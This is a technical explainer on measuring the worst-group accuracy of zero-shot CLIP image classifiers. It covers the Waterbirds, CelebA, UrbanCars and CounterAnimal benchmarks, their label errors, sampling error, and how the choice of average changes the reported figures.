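# Measuring the worst-group accuracy of zero-shot CLIP

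## Zero-shot classification and the worst group

Zero-shot classification labels images without training a classifier for the task. A model compares the image with a short written description of each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird", and outputs the class whose description matches best. The best-known such model is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Many later models work the same way. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) lists image retrieval, content moderation, recommendation engines and text-to-image generation among the uses of these models.

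A zero-shot CLIP model can have high average accuracy while mislabeling most images of one kind. For example, it may label nearly every waterbird on a lake correctly but label most waterbirds in a forest as landbirds. Worst-group accuracy measures this failure. The evaluator groups the test images by class and by background, or by some other misleading property, computes the accuracy in each group, and reports the lowest.

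### Training on image-caption pairs

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the text encoder turns a sentence into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million captioned images, as described in the original CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021).

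Training runs in batches of N image-caption pairs. Any of the N images in a batch could in principle go with any of the N captions, which makes N × N combinations, and only N of them are true pairs. Each training step adjusts both encoders so that the embeddings of true pairs become more similar and those of false pairs less so. You, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations*, write the probability that image *i* goes with caption *j* as

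$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, v_i \cdot u_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(\beta\, v_i \cdot u_k)}$$

where $v_i$ is the embedding of the image, $u_j$ is the embedding of the caption, and both have length one. The number β sets how strongly the probabilities favour the closest match. Training pushes up the probability of the true caption for each image and, by the same calculation in the other direction, of the true image for each caption.

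This objective doesn't distinguish the object from its surroundings. If the caption mentions a pelican and the image shows a pelican over the sea, the model can use the sea to help match the image to the caption.

### One photograph, two prompts

According to OpenAI's *CLIP*, the web page that introduced the model, a user applies it to a classification task by supplying the names of the categories. The word or phrase that stands for a class, such as "waterbird", is the class name. The sentence around it, such as "a photo of a ...", is the template, and the template with the class name filled in is the prompt. Classification then takes five steps:

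1. The image encoder computes the embedding of the photograph.
2. The text encoder computes the embedding of one prompt per class.
3. The program divides every embedding by its length, so that only its direction matters.
4. It multiplies the image embedding with each prompt embedding, number by number, and adds up the products. The result is the cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1.
5. It outputs the class with the largest similarity.

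In the notation of Sarridis and colleagues, the whole rule is

$$f(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(\phi_I(x),\, \phi_T(t_c)\big)$$

with $x$ the image, $t_c$ the prompt for class $c$, $\phi_I$ and $\phi_T$ the two encoders, and sim the cosine similarity.

A photograph of a mallard, which is a waterbird, in front of a bamboo forest might have a similarity of 0.24 to "a photo of a waterbird" and 0.26 to "a photo of a landbird" (all similarities here are invented). CLIP picks the class with the higher similarity, so it wrongly outputs "landbird". To get probabilities as well, we multiply the similarities by β and put them through the same kind of fraction as in training. With β = 100, the difference of 0.02 gives the wrong class a probability of 88%. If the same duck on a lake scores 0.27 for "waterbird" and 0.24 for "landbird", the output is correct, with a probability of 95%.

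The margin puts this comparison into one number. It is the image's similarity to the correct class's prompt minus its similarity to the other class's prompt:

$$m(x) = \mathrm{sim}\big(\phi_I(x),\, \phi_T(t_{\text{correct}})\big) - \mathrm{sim}\big(\phi_I(x),\, \phi_T(t_{\text{other}})\big)$$

The mallard has a margin of −0.02 in front of bamboo and +0.03 on the lake. A negative margin means the label is wrong. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses the margin to analyse how the background can outweigh the object. Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, so a slightly negative margin counts the same as a very negative one.

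The encoders are fixed, so a user of this classifier sets only the prompts. Nobody has fitted a threshold to birds, and changing a class name can shift the margin of every image.

### Groups and the lowest accuracy among them

The forest behind the mallard is an example of a spurious attribute, a property that correlates with the class in some data but does not define it. A duck among bamboo is still a duck, even if most photographs of ducks show water. Two benchmarks are common in this field. Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds with their backgrounds replaced. Its classes are waterbird and landbird, and the spurious attribute is the background, water or land. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, with hair colour as the class and gender as the spurious attribute.

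A group is all the test images that share a class and a value of the spurious attribute. In the Waterbirds benchmark, waterbirds on land are one of four groups. Each additional spurious attribute multiplies the number of groups. UrbanCars, a benchmark of urban and country cars, varies both the background and a second object in the scene, so it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 groups.

For a group $g$ with $n_g$ test images, the accuracy is the share of those images with a correct label, and worst-group accuracy is the minimum over all groups:

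$$\mathrm{acc}_g = \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{(x,y) \in g} \mathbf{1}[f(x) = y], \qquad \mathrm{WGA} = \min_{g}\ \mathrm{acc}_g$$

Here $y$ is the correct class of image $x$, and the bold 1 equals 1 if the predicted label is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

Peng and colleagues published the accuracy of four CLIP models on each of the four Waterbirds groups. All four models were trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of more than two billion image-text pairs. The letter in a model's name gives its size (B for base, L for large, H for huge), and the number is the width in pixels of the patches the model cuts each image into. The last column is the share of all test images that the model labels correctly.

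| Model | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | Test average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 88.5% | **34.6%** | 59.0% | 94.4% | 64.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.6% | 63.8% | **50.9%** | 86.0% | 77.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | 95.3% | **52.5%** | 71.0% | 92.5% | 75.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | 96.3% | 71.7% | **41.3%** | 68.9% | 77.6% |

Every model in the table classifies both landbirds and waterbirds more accurately on their usual background than on the other one. The worst group, in bold, varies by model. It is landbirds on water for ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, and waterbirds on land for the other two, so checking only one of these groups would miss the worst group in half of the models. Average accuracy is no substitute for worst-group accuracy either. ViT-B/16 and ViT-H/14 differ by less than half a point on average but by almost ten points in their worst group.

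Two of the bold figures are below 50%, the accuracy expected from random guessing between two classes, so the errors are systematic. They need not all come from the background, though. ViT-H/14 labels only 68.9% of waterbirds correctly even on water, so it tends to favour "landbird" in general, and the land background lowers its accuracy by another 28 points. Worst-group accuracy combines the two effects, and separating them requires comparing the two groups of the same class.

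### From supervised classifiers to CLIP

Worst-group accuracy comes from work on supervised classifiers, which learn from labelled examples. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset to study classifiers that learn the background instead of the bird (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). In the training set, they deliberately placed 95% of the waterbirds against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land.

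They then trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on this set. Its accuracy on new images was 97.3% on average, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, and 60.0% in the worst group. On CelebA, where 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The networks classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly even in the worst group, so the weakness appeared only on new images. An ordinary test average would barely show it. If waterbirds on land make up 56 of 4,795 images, a classifier can get all of them wrong and lose little more than one percentage point.

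Sagawa and colleagues wanted a classifier that stays accurate when the proportions of the groups change, which is why they report the minimum accuracy rather than, say, the spread between groups. If group $g$ makes up a share $q_g$ of the images in a new setting, the expected accuracy there is the sum of $q_g \times \mathrm{acc}_g$ over all groups. This weighted average cannot be lower than the lowest group accuracy, and equals it only when every image belongs to the worst group. Worst-group accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the expected accuracy for every possible mixture of the groups, as long as the images within each group resemble those in the test set. The bound may not hold if the images within a group change, for example if they include a species of duck that the test set lacks.

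It is not obvious that any of this applies to CLIP, because a zero-shot classifier is not trained on the skewed Waterbirds images and so cannot have learned the shortcut from them. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* argued more generally that a zero-shot model should not be able to exploit patterns that hold only in a particular dataset, because it has never trained on that dataset. The results seemed to support this. Models are usually much less accurate on seven variants of ImageNet, the standard photograph benchmark with 1,000 classes, than on ImageNet itself, and zero-shot CLIP reduced that gap by up to 75%. A footnote added the caveat, which turned out to matter, that a zero-shot model can still exploit a correlation that holds in both its own training data and the test data.

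Later work supports the caution by attributing CLIP's robustness to its training data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) traces the smaller drops on ImageNet variants to the data and rules out the number of training images as the cause. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that zero-shot models from six pretraining sources were the most robust for each architecture, but zero-shot models trained on ImageNet-Captions were not robust. Those models should have been robust too if the zero-shot procedure itself were the source.

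Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, point out that researchers typically built the existing test sets around the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained models. A CLIP model can do well on these sets and still rely on different spurious features. Researchers also normally report a single accuracy for each ImageNet variant, which hides failures on a small group.

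In *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, Zhang and Ré (2022) applied the group measure to zero-shot models, testing 11 of them on 9 benchmarks. On Waterbirds, CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder scored 92.2% on average and 36.6% in the worst group. A larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, scored 87.3% and 25.7%. The ViT-L/14 in the table above did much better in its worst group, which suggests that the architecture's name alone doesn't determine the score. The largest gap in the study, 80.7 points, is less relevant here because it came from a benchmark whose groups are subclasses, such as gibbons and gorillas within the class of apes, and involves no misleading background.

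These figures are mixed compared with the supervised results. The zero-shot ResNet-50 had lower worst-group accuracy than Sagawa and colleagues' trained network on Waterbirds (36.6% against 60.0%), but much higher worst-group accuracy on CelebA (74.0% against 41.1%). Skipping the skewed training set seems to help with hair colour. When Zhang and Ré trained a simple linear classifier on the same CLIP embeddings of CelebA, average accuracy rose from 81.9% to 94.7%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 74.0% to 11.9%. The original argument for zero-shot models was therefore partly right, but shortcuts can also come from sources other than the benchmark's training set.

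Worst-group accuracy has since become a standard measure for these models. *SAGE* (2025), which proposes a way of choosing better prompts, treats it as the primary measure of robustness, and *Compositionality with Primitives* (2026) still reports it on Waterbirds and CelebA. Zero-shot use also has no task-specific stage at which anyone could correct a bias before it reaches the user, as Sarridis and colleagues note.

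A person who wants to sort wildlife photographs with CLIP usually starts with a downloaded model, a couple of class names and an average accuracy from somebody else's benchmark. That average can be high even when the model fails on one group of images. Worst-group accuracy can reveal the failure and takes one line of code to calculate, but the user must first decide which attribute to suspect, such as the background, and then find test images with a known class and background, including enough of the rare combinations.

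## Choosing the test images

To get images of rare combinations, such as waterbirds on land, some researchers paste objects onto new backgrounds, as in Waterbirds and UrbanCars. Others use photo collections large enough to contain these combinations, as in CelebA and CounterAnimal.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

The birds in Waterbirds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 species with an outline of each bird. Sagawa and colleagues labeled seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls, pelicans and terns) and waterfowl (such as mallards, grebes and mergansers) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. They cut out each bird along its outline and pasted it onto a scene from the Places dataset. The water backgrounds show oceans or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forests.

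The test set has half of each class on land and half on water, whereas 95% of the birds in the training set are on the matching background. With the training proportions, only about 64 of the 1,284 waterbirds in the test set would be on land, too few to measure accuracy precisely. The even split gives 642. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) also lists a validation set of 1,199 images with the same even split, which can be used to try out prompts.

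The CelebA photographs come with yes-or-no labels for many attributes, and the benchmark uses two of them, blond hair and male. Pasting can't produce more photographs of blond men, so the test set is as skewed as the training set.

| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds** | | |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
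| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| **CelebA** | | |
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 180 |

For a zero-shot model, the precision of the score depends only on the test column. The test set has 180 blond men, so one photograph changes that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point. The training column still matters for reading published results, because some averages weight the groups by their training proportions.

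### UrbanCars

*A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) describes how the images in UrbanCars, with their two spurious attributes, come together from three sources:

- **The car** comes from Stanford Cars, a set of 196 car models. Sedans, hatchbacks and similar models form the class "urban car", and pickups, vans and similar models form the class "country car".
- **The background** comes from Places. Urban scenes include alleys, crosswalks and gas stations, and country scenes are forest, field and desert roads.
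- **The second object** comes from LVIS, a collection of images with outlined objects. Urban objects include fire hydrants, stop signs and parking meters, and country objects are cows, horses and sheep.

The training set has 4,000 images per class. According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), the background matches the class in 95% of them, and the second object independently matches it in 95%. In each class, both attributes are therefore expected to match in 4,000 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 3,610 images, only the background in 190, only the second object in 190, and neither in 10. The test set has 500 images across all eight groups, an average of about 62 per group, so one image changes a group's accuracy by about 1.6 points.

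### CounterAnimal

CounterAnimal contains natural photographs only. Wang and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. They searched iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife observations, for animal names from ImageNet and collected the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal.
2. They removed photographs with a wrong label, damaged pixels, several kinds of animal, or an animal that was mostly hidden or small.
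3. They labelled the background of each remaining photograph with one of 14 words, such as "snow", "grass", "sky" or "human".
4. They classified the photographs with one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, and kept the animals whose accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds.

For each animal, the background with the highest accuracy became the easy group and the one with the lowest became the hard group. For example, the model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. Because the groups are based on background, the hard group also contains many photographs that the model classified correctly. The final set has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 animals.

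Wang and colleagues report one average accuracy for all easy photographs and another for all hard ones. Worst-group accuracy, as defined earlier, would instead be the lowest accuracy among the 90 combinations of animal and background.

### Benchmarks with other kinds of groups

Researchers also report CLIP's worst-group accuracy on benchmarks whose groups are not defined by a misleading background. Zhang and Ré distinguish groups defined by spurious attributes from those defined by subclass or data source. The table classifies six other benchmarks this way.

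| Benchmark | Task | How groups within a class differ | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | Name a broad category of animal | Kind of animal, such as gibbon or gorilla among apes | Subclasses |
| CIFAR-10.02 | Name the object or animal in a tiny image | Which of two similar datasets the image comes from | Data sources |
| PACS | Name an object or animal | Photograph, painting, cartoon or sketch | Data sources |
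| VLCS | Name an object or animal | Which of four photo datasets the image comes from | Data sources |
| COVID-19 X-rays | Diagnose a chest X-ray | A property of the patient or the hospital | Spurious attribute |
| FMoW | Name the land use in a satellite image | Region of the world | Data sources, by place |

A low score means something different in each case. On Living-17, it may mean only that the model does not connect gibbons with the word "ape". The X-ray case is closer to Waterbirds. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how models trained to detect pneumonia relied on hospital-specific marks instead of signs in the lungs. FMoW is a borderline case, since a region can also act as a spurious attribute if some types of land use are more common there.

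### What "spurious" means for CLIP

Sarridis and colleagues specify that a spurious attribute correlates with the class in the training distribution. For a classifier trained on Waterbirds, anyone can check this by counting the training images of each class on each background. CLIP learned from web data, so the background is spurious for CLIP only if waterbirds also appear mostly on water in that data.

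That is plausible for ducks and lakes, but less clear for hair colour. In the CelebA training set, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. Blond hair may be more or less strongly associated with women in the captions CLIP learned from than in these photographs of celebrities. If the association in the captions is weak, low accuracy on blond men must have another cause. For example, annotators may have applied the word "blond" differently to men with short hair.

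The linear classifier from the previous section supports this caution. It did far worse than zero-shot CLIP on the same embeddings, so most of the failure CelebA is known for came from its training set.

A low worst-group score on one of these benchmarks shows that CLIP makes many errors in that group. If accuracy on waterbirds is also much lower on land than on water, the background probably contributes to the errors. Neither result shows that CLIP learned a link between waterbirds and water from the web. A forest background might instead raise the image's similarity to "landbird" because the word contains "land".

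A high score is also limited evidence of robustness. Sagawa and colleagues chose backgrounds and gender because they expected supervised classifiers to exploit them. CLIP may have learned other associations from web data that neither benchmark covers.

### Choosing images by one model's errors

Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal to address this last problem. They argue that a test of CLIP should contain the associations CLIP has actually learned, and that researchers should find these by looking at where a CLIP model fails. They therefore deliberately biased the selection towards CLIP.

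One objection to choosing images by one model's errors is that it puts that model at a disadvantage. Part of any measured difference between backgrounds is chance. The final groups average about 159 easy and 132 hard photographs per animal. With groups of that size and an accuracy of 70% to 80%, two equally difficult backgrounds will differ by more than five points about one time in three. Picking the best and the worst of several backgrounds makes such chance differences more likely. They count against the model used to choose the backgrounds, but there is no reason to expect the same differences in another model's results.

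The results partly fit this objection. The model used to select the images drops by 30.2 points, the most of any CLIP model tested. Models with the same architecture but other training data drop by 22 to 24 points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave both this architecture and LAION-400M out of their comparisons of model and data size. But every other CLIP model also loses at least nine points, which chance errors by the selecting model cannot explain.

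Wang and colleagues found ImageNet-trained models more robust than CLIP on CounterAnimal, but they did not use any ImageNet-trained model to choose the images. Choosing images that such a model gets wrong might well reverse the result. CounterAnimal is therefore stronger evidence that many CLIP models share a weakness than that CLIP is less robust than older models.

### Wrong labels and unnatural images

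Waterbirds has errors in both its backgrounds and its class labels. In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) found that some background photographs from Places already contain birds, so an image labelled "landbird" may show both a landbird and a waterbird. They removed these images by hand. They also found landbirds labelled as waterbirds because of similar species names, and corrected those labels.

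A later list of species labels suggests that a text search for "tern" could have caused the naming errors. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built WATERBIRD-EDIT, another set based on CUB, in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*. Their list marks the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as water species. None is a waterbird, but all three names contain the letters "tern", and terns are on the list of seabirds.

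If Waterbirds has the same three errors, the three mislabelled species would account for roughly 87 of the 1,284 test images labelled "waterbird", or 7%. This estimate assumes about 59 photographs per species in CUB, with about half of them in the test set. A model that correctly recognised all of these birds as landbirds would lose about seven points of accuracy on waterbirds.

The labels for some other species are doubtful but not clearly wrong. Kingfishers are neither seabirds nor waterfowl, so they count as landbirds under the rule, although many of them dive for fish. CLIP learned the word "waterbird" from text written by people who may classify these birds differently.

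It is hard to tell how much the errors affect published scores. After the corrections, a ResNet-50 trained in the standard way reached 80.8% in the worst group, which Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues compare with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported. But the two figures come from different training runs, and the training settings may explain much of the 21-point difference. On the original images, Sagawa and colleagues' networks scored from 6.7% to 60.0% without any special treatment of the groups, depending on the length of training and the strength of regularisation (a penalty that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely).

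In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) rebuilt Waterbirds with Sagawa and colleagues' procedure but left out background photographs that contained birds, to remove label noise. On the new images, a CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B scored 50.7% in the worst group. Peng and colleagues' ViT-B/16, also trained on LAION-2B, scored 50.9% on the original Waterbirds. Neither model was trained on Waterbirds. The prompts may have differed, so the close match could be partly luck. Still, it gives no sign that birds in the backgrounds are the main reason for CLIP's low score. The rebuild does not address the species labels.

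Pasting causes a different problem, since the images look unnatural. An albatross may stand in a bamboo forest, lit differently from the scene. In UrbanCars, the square around the car is always half as wide as the image, and the square around the second object is a quarter as wide. A fire hydrant can therefore be half as large as a pickup truck. The two squares cover at most 31% of the image. The rest is background, which may have more influence than it would in an ordinary photograph of a car.

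The classes in UrbanCars are also debatable. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* lists the Aston Martin V8 Vantage coupé as an urban car and the convertible as a country car.

CelebA's photographs are real, but labelling someone's hair as blond or not is a judgement. Dark blond, dyed and greying hair don't fall clearly into either class, and lighting changes the apparent colour. The non-blond class is also a mixture. Sagawa and colleagues call it "dark", while Sarridis and colleagues describe it with prompts for black, brown, red, grey and auburn hair and for bald people. A model's prediction can differ from the label on a borderline photograph even if the model doesn't rely on gender at all.

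### What each benchmark can show

Waterbirds is the best of the four for measuring the effect of the background. Its designers chose the background for each bird, so the waterbirds on land should be similar to the waterbirds on water. The species errors should also be about equally common in both groups, so they distort each group's accuracy more than they distort the difference between the two. Waterbirds cannot show how often a background misleads CLIP in real photographs.

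CelebA can show whether a model recognises blond hair, as labelled by the annotators, less reliably in men than in women. It cannot show whether a gap comes from an association the model learned or from inconsistent labels. The test set has only 180 blond men, so small differences between models mean little.

Of the four datasets, only UrbanCars can show how accuracy changes when two misleading attributes occur together. Its groups are small and its scenes are artificial, so accuracy on it is a poor estimate of what a user would get on street photographs.

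Researchers can use CounterAnimal to show that accuracy changes with the background in natural photographs, but they cannot attribute the whole change to the background, because the animals may differ too. For example, a vulture in the sky has its wings spread, while a vulture in a tree usually has them folded.

None of these benchmarks replaces a test on the user's own classes. Someone who sorts wildlife photographs can build such a test without making composite images, by adapting the method behind WATERBIRD-EDIT. That dataset keeps the original CUB photographs and uses a vision-language model, LLaVA, to label whether each background contains any water. The model's labels can be wrong, so the user should check a sample by hand, especially in the smallest group, where a few wrong labels can change the score by several points.

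## Computing the scores and reading published figures

The evaluator can compute the scores by counting, using a table with one row per test image that records its class, attribute and prediction. Most papers report the worst-group accuracy next to an average, and the average depends on how much weight each group gets.

### Three averages from one set of predictions

Peng and colleagues published all four group accuracies for their models, so anyone can recompute the averages. These are the figures for their ViT-B/32:

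| Group | Accuracy | Test images | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 88.47% | 2,255 | 3,498 |
| Landbird on water | 34.55% | 2,255 | 184 |
| Waterbird on land | 59.03% | 642 | 56 |
| Waterbird on water | 94.39% | 642 | 1,057 |

The test average weights each group by its share of the 5,794 test images:

$$\frac{2255 \times 88.47 + 2255 \times 34.55 + 642 \times 59.03 + 642 \times 94.39}{5794} = 64.9\%$$

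The training-weighted average uses the same four accuracies but takes the weights from the training set:

$$\frac{3498 \times 88.47 + 184 \times 34.55 + 56 \times 59.03 + 1057 \times 94.39}{4795} = 87.4\%$$

The group mean gives every group the same weight:

$$\frac{88.47 + 34.55 + 59.03 + 94.39}{4} = 69.1\%$$

The model and its predictions are the same in all three cases. The training-weighted average is 22 points above the test average mainly because landbirds on water, the worst group, make up 39% of the test images but only 4% of the training images.

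Training weights make sense for the supervised classifiers that Sagawa and colleagues studied, because the weighted average estimates a classifier's accuracy on new images with the same mix of groups as its training set. A zero-shot model has no such training set, so the weights don't describe the data it learned from or the images a user will give it. Here they mainly make the figures comparable with older ones.

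The same calculation for all four of Peng and colleagues' models gives:

| Model | Worst group | Test average | Training-weighted average | Group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 34.6% | 64.9% | 87.4% | 69.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 50.9% | 77.2% | 91.7% | 74.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | 52.5% | 75.7% | 92.8% | 77.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | 41.3% | 77.6% | 88.6% | 69.5% |

With training weights, all four models look like good classifiers with one weak spot, but on the test average they mislabel between a fifth and a third of the images. The ranking also changes, with ViT-H/14 first on the test average and third on the other two measures.

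The choice of average changes every measure that includes it, but not the worst-group accuracy itself. Many papers report the gap, which is the average minus the worst-group accuracy. For ViT-B/32, the gap is 30 points with the test average, 35 with the group mean and 53 with training weights. *SAGE* also reports the harmonic mean of the average and the worst-group accuracy, 2 × average × worst / (average + worst), which is low if either of them is low. It is 45.1% with the test average and 49.5% with training weights.

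Peng and colleagues report a fourth kind of average for UrbanCars. They measure accuracy on three sets of images: those where both the background and the second object match the car, those where only the background doesn't match, and those where only the object doesn't match. For ViT-B/32 these accuracies are 79.6%, 36.4% and 75.2%, and the reported average, 63.73%, is their mean. This average leaves out the images where neither matches, which may well be the hardest. Peng and colleagues also describe a test set of 1,000 images, twice the size given earlier, so UrbanCars scores from different papers may not come from the same images.

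### Sampling error

A group accuracy is an estimate from a limited number of photographs. If the images in a group are a random sample of similar images, an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ of them has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

and the accuracy on an unlimited supply of such images will usually lie within about two standard errors of the measured value. The first two rows below use ViT-B/32's accuracies, and the last two use assumed ones.

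| Group | Images | Accuracy | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, landbirds on water | 2,255 | 34.6% | 1.0 | ±2.0 points |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 642 | 59.0% | 1.9 | ±3.8 points |
| CelebA, blond men | 180 | 75% | 3.2 | ±6.3 points |
| UrbanCars, one of eight groups | 125 | 50% | 4.5 | ±8.8 points |

A two-point difference in accuracy for waterbirds on land is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another, and for blond men even a five-point difference may be due to chance.

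Comparing two models or two prompts on the same images allows a more precise test, because many images are easy or hard for both. Only the images on which they disagree matter. If the first is right and the second wrong on $b$ images, and the reverse holds on $c$ images, the difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose a new prompt corrects the predictions for 15 of the 180 blond men but introduces errors for 9 others. Accuracy rises by 3.3 points with a standard error of 2.7, so the evidence that the new prompt is better is still weak. This calculation requires the predictions for each image, which is a good reason to keep them.

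The ± figures in published tables often don't measure how much a score would change with different photographs. In their appendix, Zhang and Ré report the standard deviation over three random seeds. For zero-shot classification it is almost always 0.0, because a zero-shot classifier with a fixed prompt involves no random step.

The formula can also understate the uncertainty. The 642 waterbirds on land come from only a few dozen species, and a model that mislabels one photograph of a species will often mislabel the others too. Someone whose photographs show different species should expect a larger deviation than ±3.8 points.

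### Why the lowest score tends to be too low

Taking the minimum adds a bias. Suppose that two groups of 642 images both have a true accuracy of 60%. On any particular test set, one will come out a little higher by chance and the other a little lower, and the evaluator reports the lower one. With independent errors of equal size, the expected minimum is

$$a - \frac{\mathrm{SE}}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 60 - 0.56 \times 1.9 = 58.9\%$$

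More generally, the expected value of the minimum is never higher than the lowest true accuracy. How far it falls below depends on three things:

- **The distance between the groups.** The two lowest groups of ViT-B/32 are 24 points apart. Chance will almost never reverse their order, so the bias is negligible.
- **The size of the groups.** If blond men and non-blond men both had a true accuracy of 75%, the expected minimum would be 73.7%. Nearly all of the shortfall would come from the 180 blond men.
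- **The number of groups.** CounterAnimal has 90 combinations of animal and background, with about 145 photographs each. If the true accuracy were 75% in all of them, the lowest measured accuracy would still be around 66%.

The last case matters when comparing benchmarks, because a benchmark with many small groups will give a lower worst-group accuracy even if the model is equally good on every group.

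One remedy is to find the worst group on the validation set and report that group's accuracy on the test set. The test data then don't affect which group is chosen, so the downward bias disappears. The result can instead be slightly too high if the chosen group isn't the true worst group.

Choosing prompts can bias the score in the other direction. If an evaluator tries many templates on the test set and reports the highest worst-group accuracy, that score is partly luck. Zhang and Ré avoided this by choosing the template with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation images. Their zero-shot scores therefore come from a tuned template, even though the models were not trained on the task.

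### The first broad measurement

Zhang and Ré made the first broad measurement of worst-group accuracy in zero-shot models. They tested 11 models, including seven versions of CLIP, two of CLOOB (a similar image-text model), and two GPT-Neo language models for the two text benchmarks.

The table gives the zero-shot results for CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder and, in the last two rows, for the larger GPT-Neo model. Nonliving-26 and CIFAR-10.001 are closely related to Living-17 and CIFAR-10.02.

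| Benchmark | How the groups differ | Worst group | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 36.6% | 92.2% | 55.6 |
| CelebA | Gender | 74.0% | 81.9% | 7.9 |
| Living-17 | Subclass | 6.0% | 86.7% | 80.7 |
| Nonliving-26 | Subclass | 6.0% | 72.3% | 66.3 |
| CIFAR-10.001 | Source dataset | 31.4% | 69.8% | 38.4 |
| CIFAR-10.02 | Source dataset | 39.1% | 69.9% | 30.8 |
| FMoW | World region | 10.5% | 13.2% | 2.7 |
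| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Demographic group mentioned | 16.0% | 74.8% | 58.8 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | Product category | 79.4% | 86.7% | 7.3 |

ViT-L/14 has a gap of 82.6 points on Living-17, slightly larger than the paper's headline gap of 80.7 points on the same benchmark.

The gap is a poor measure on its own. FMoW, for example, has the smallest gap in the table because the model does badly in every region.

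Besides the linear classifier mentioned earlier, also called a linear probe, Zhang and Ré trained an adapter on the ResNet-50 embeddings. The adapter is a two-layer network that transforms the image embedding before it is compared with the prompts. Each table cell gives worst-group accuracy first and average accuracy second.

| Classifier | Waterbirds | CelebA | Living-17 | CIFAR-10.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
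| Zero-shot | 36.6 / 92.2 | 74.0 / 81.9 | 6.0 / 86.7 | 39.1 / 69.9 |
| Linear probe | 7.9 / 93.5 | 11.9 / 94.7 | 53.3 / 90.8 | 51.3 / 77.7 |
| Adapter | 60.8 / 96.0 | 36.1 / 94.2 | 70.7 / 94.0 | 68.8 / 86.0 |

The linear probe had higher average accuracy than the zero-shot classifier on all four benchmarks, but its worst-group accuracy was far lower on Waterbirds and CelebA. Anyone who compared only the averages would have replaced the zero-shot classifier with a much less reliable one.

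The drop on Waterbirds doesn't occur with every model. With ViT-L/14 embeddings, the linear probe raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 25.7% to 65.9%, but again lowered it on CelebA, from 62.1% to 28.3%. *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern with a large CLIP model. Ordinary training of a linear classifier raised the Waterbirds score from 59.4% to 70.7% and lowered the CelebA score from 77.7% to 54.8%. Training a linear classifier therefore seems to hurt consistently on CelebA, but may hurt on Waterbirds only when the embeddings are weaker.

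### Working out which average a paper used

The linear probe's scores on Waterbirds also reveal how Zhang and Ré computed their averages. If the worst group has accuracy $w$ and makes up a share $s$ of the images, the average is highest when the classifier gets everything else right:

$$\text{average} \le 100 - s\,(100 - w)$$

Each of the smallest groups in the Waterbirds test set makes up 11.1% of the images, so with a worst-group accuracy of 7.9%, the test average can be at most 100 − 0.111 × 92.1 = 89.8%. The reported average of 93.5% therefore cannot be a plain test average. It also cannot be an unweighted mean of the four group accuracies, which could not exceed 77%. If the groups are weighted by their shares of the training set, waterbirds on land count for only 1.2%, so an average of 93.5% is easily possible.

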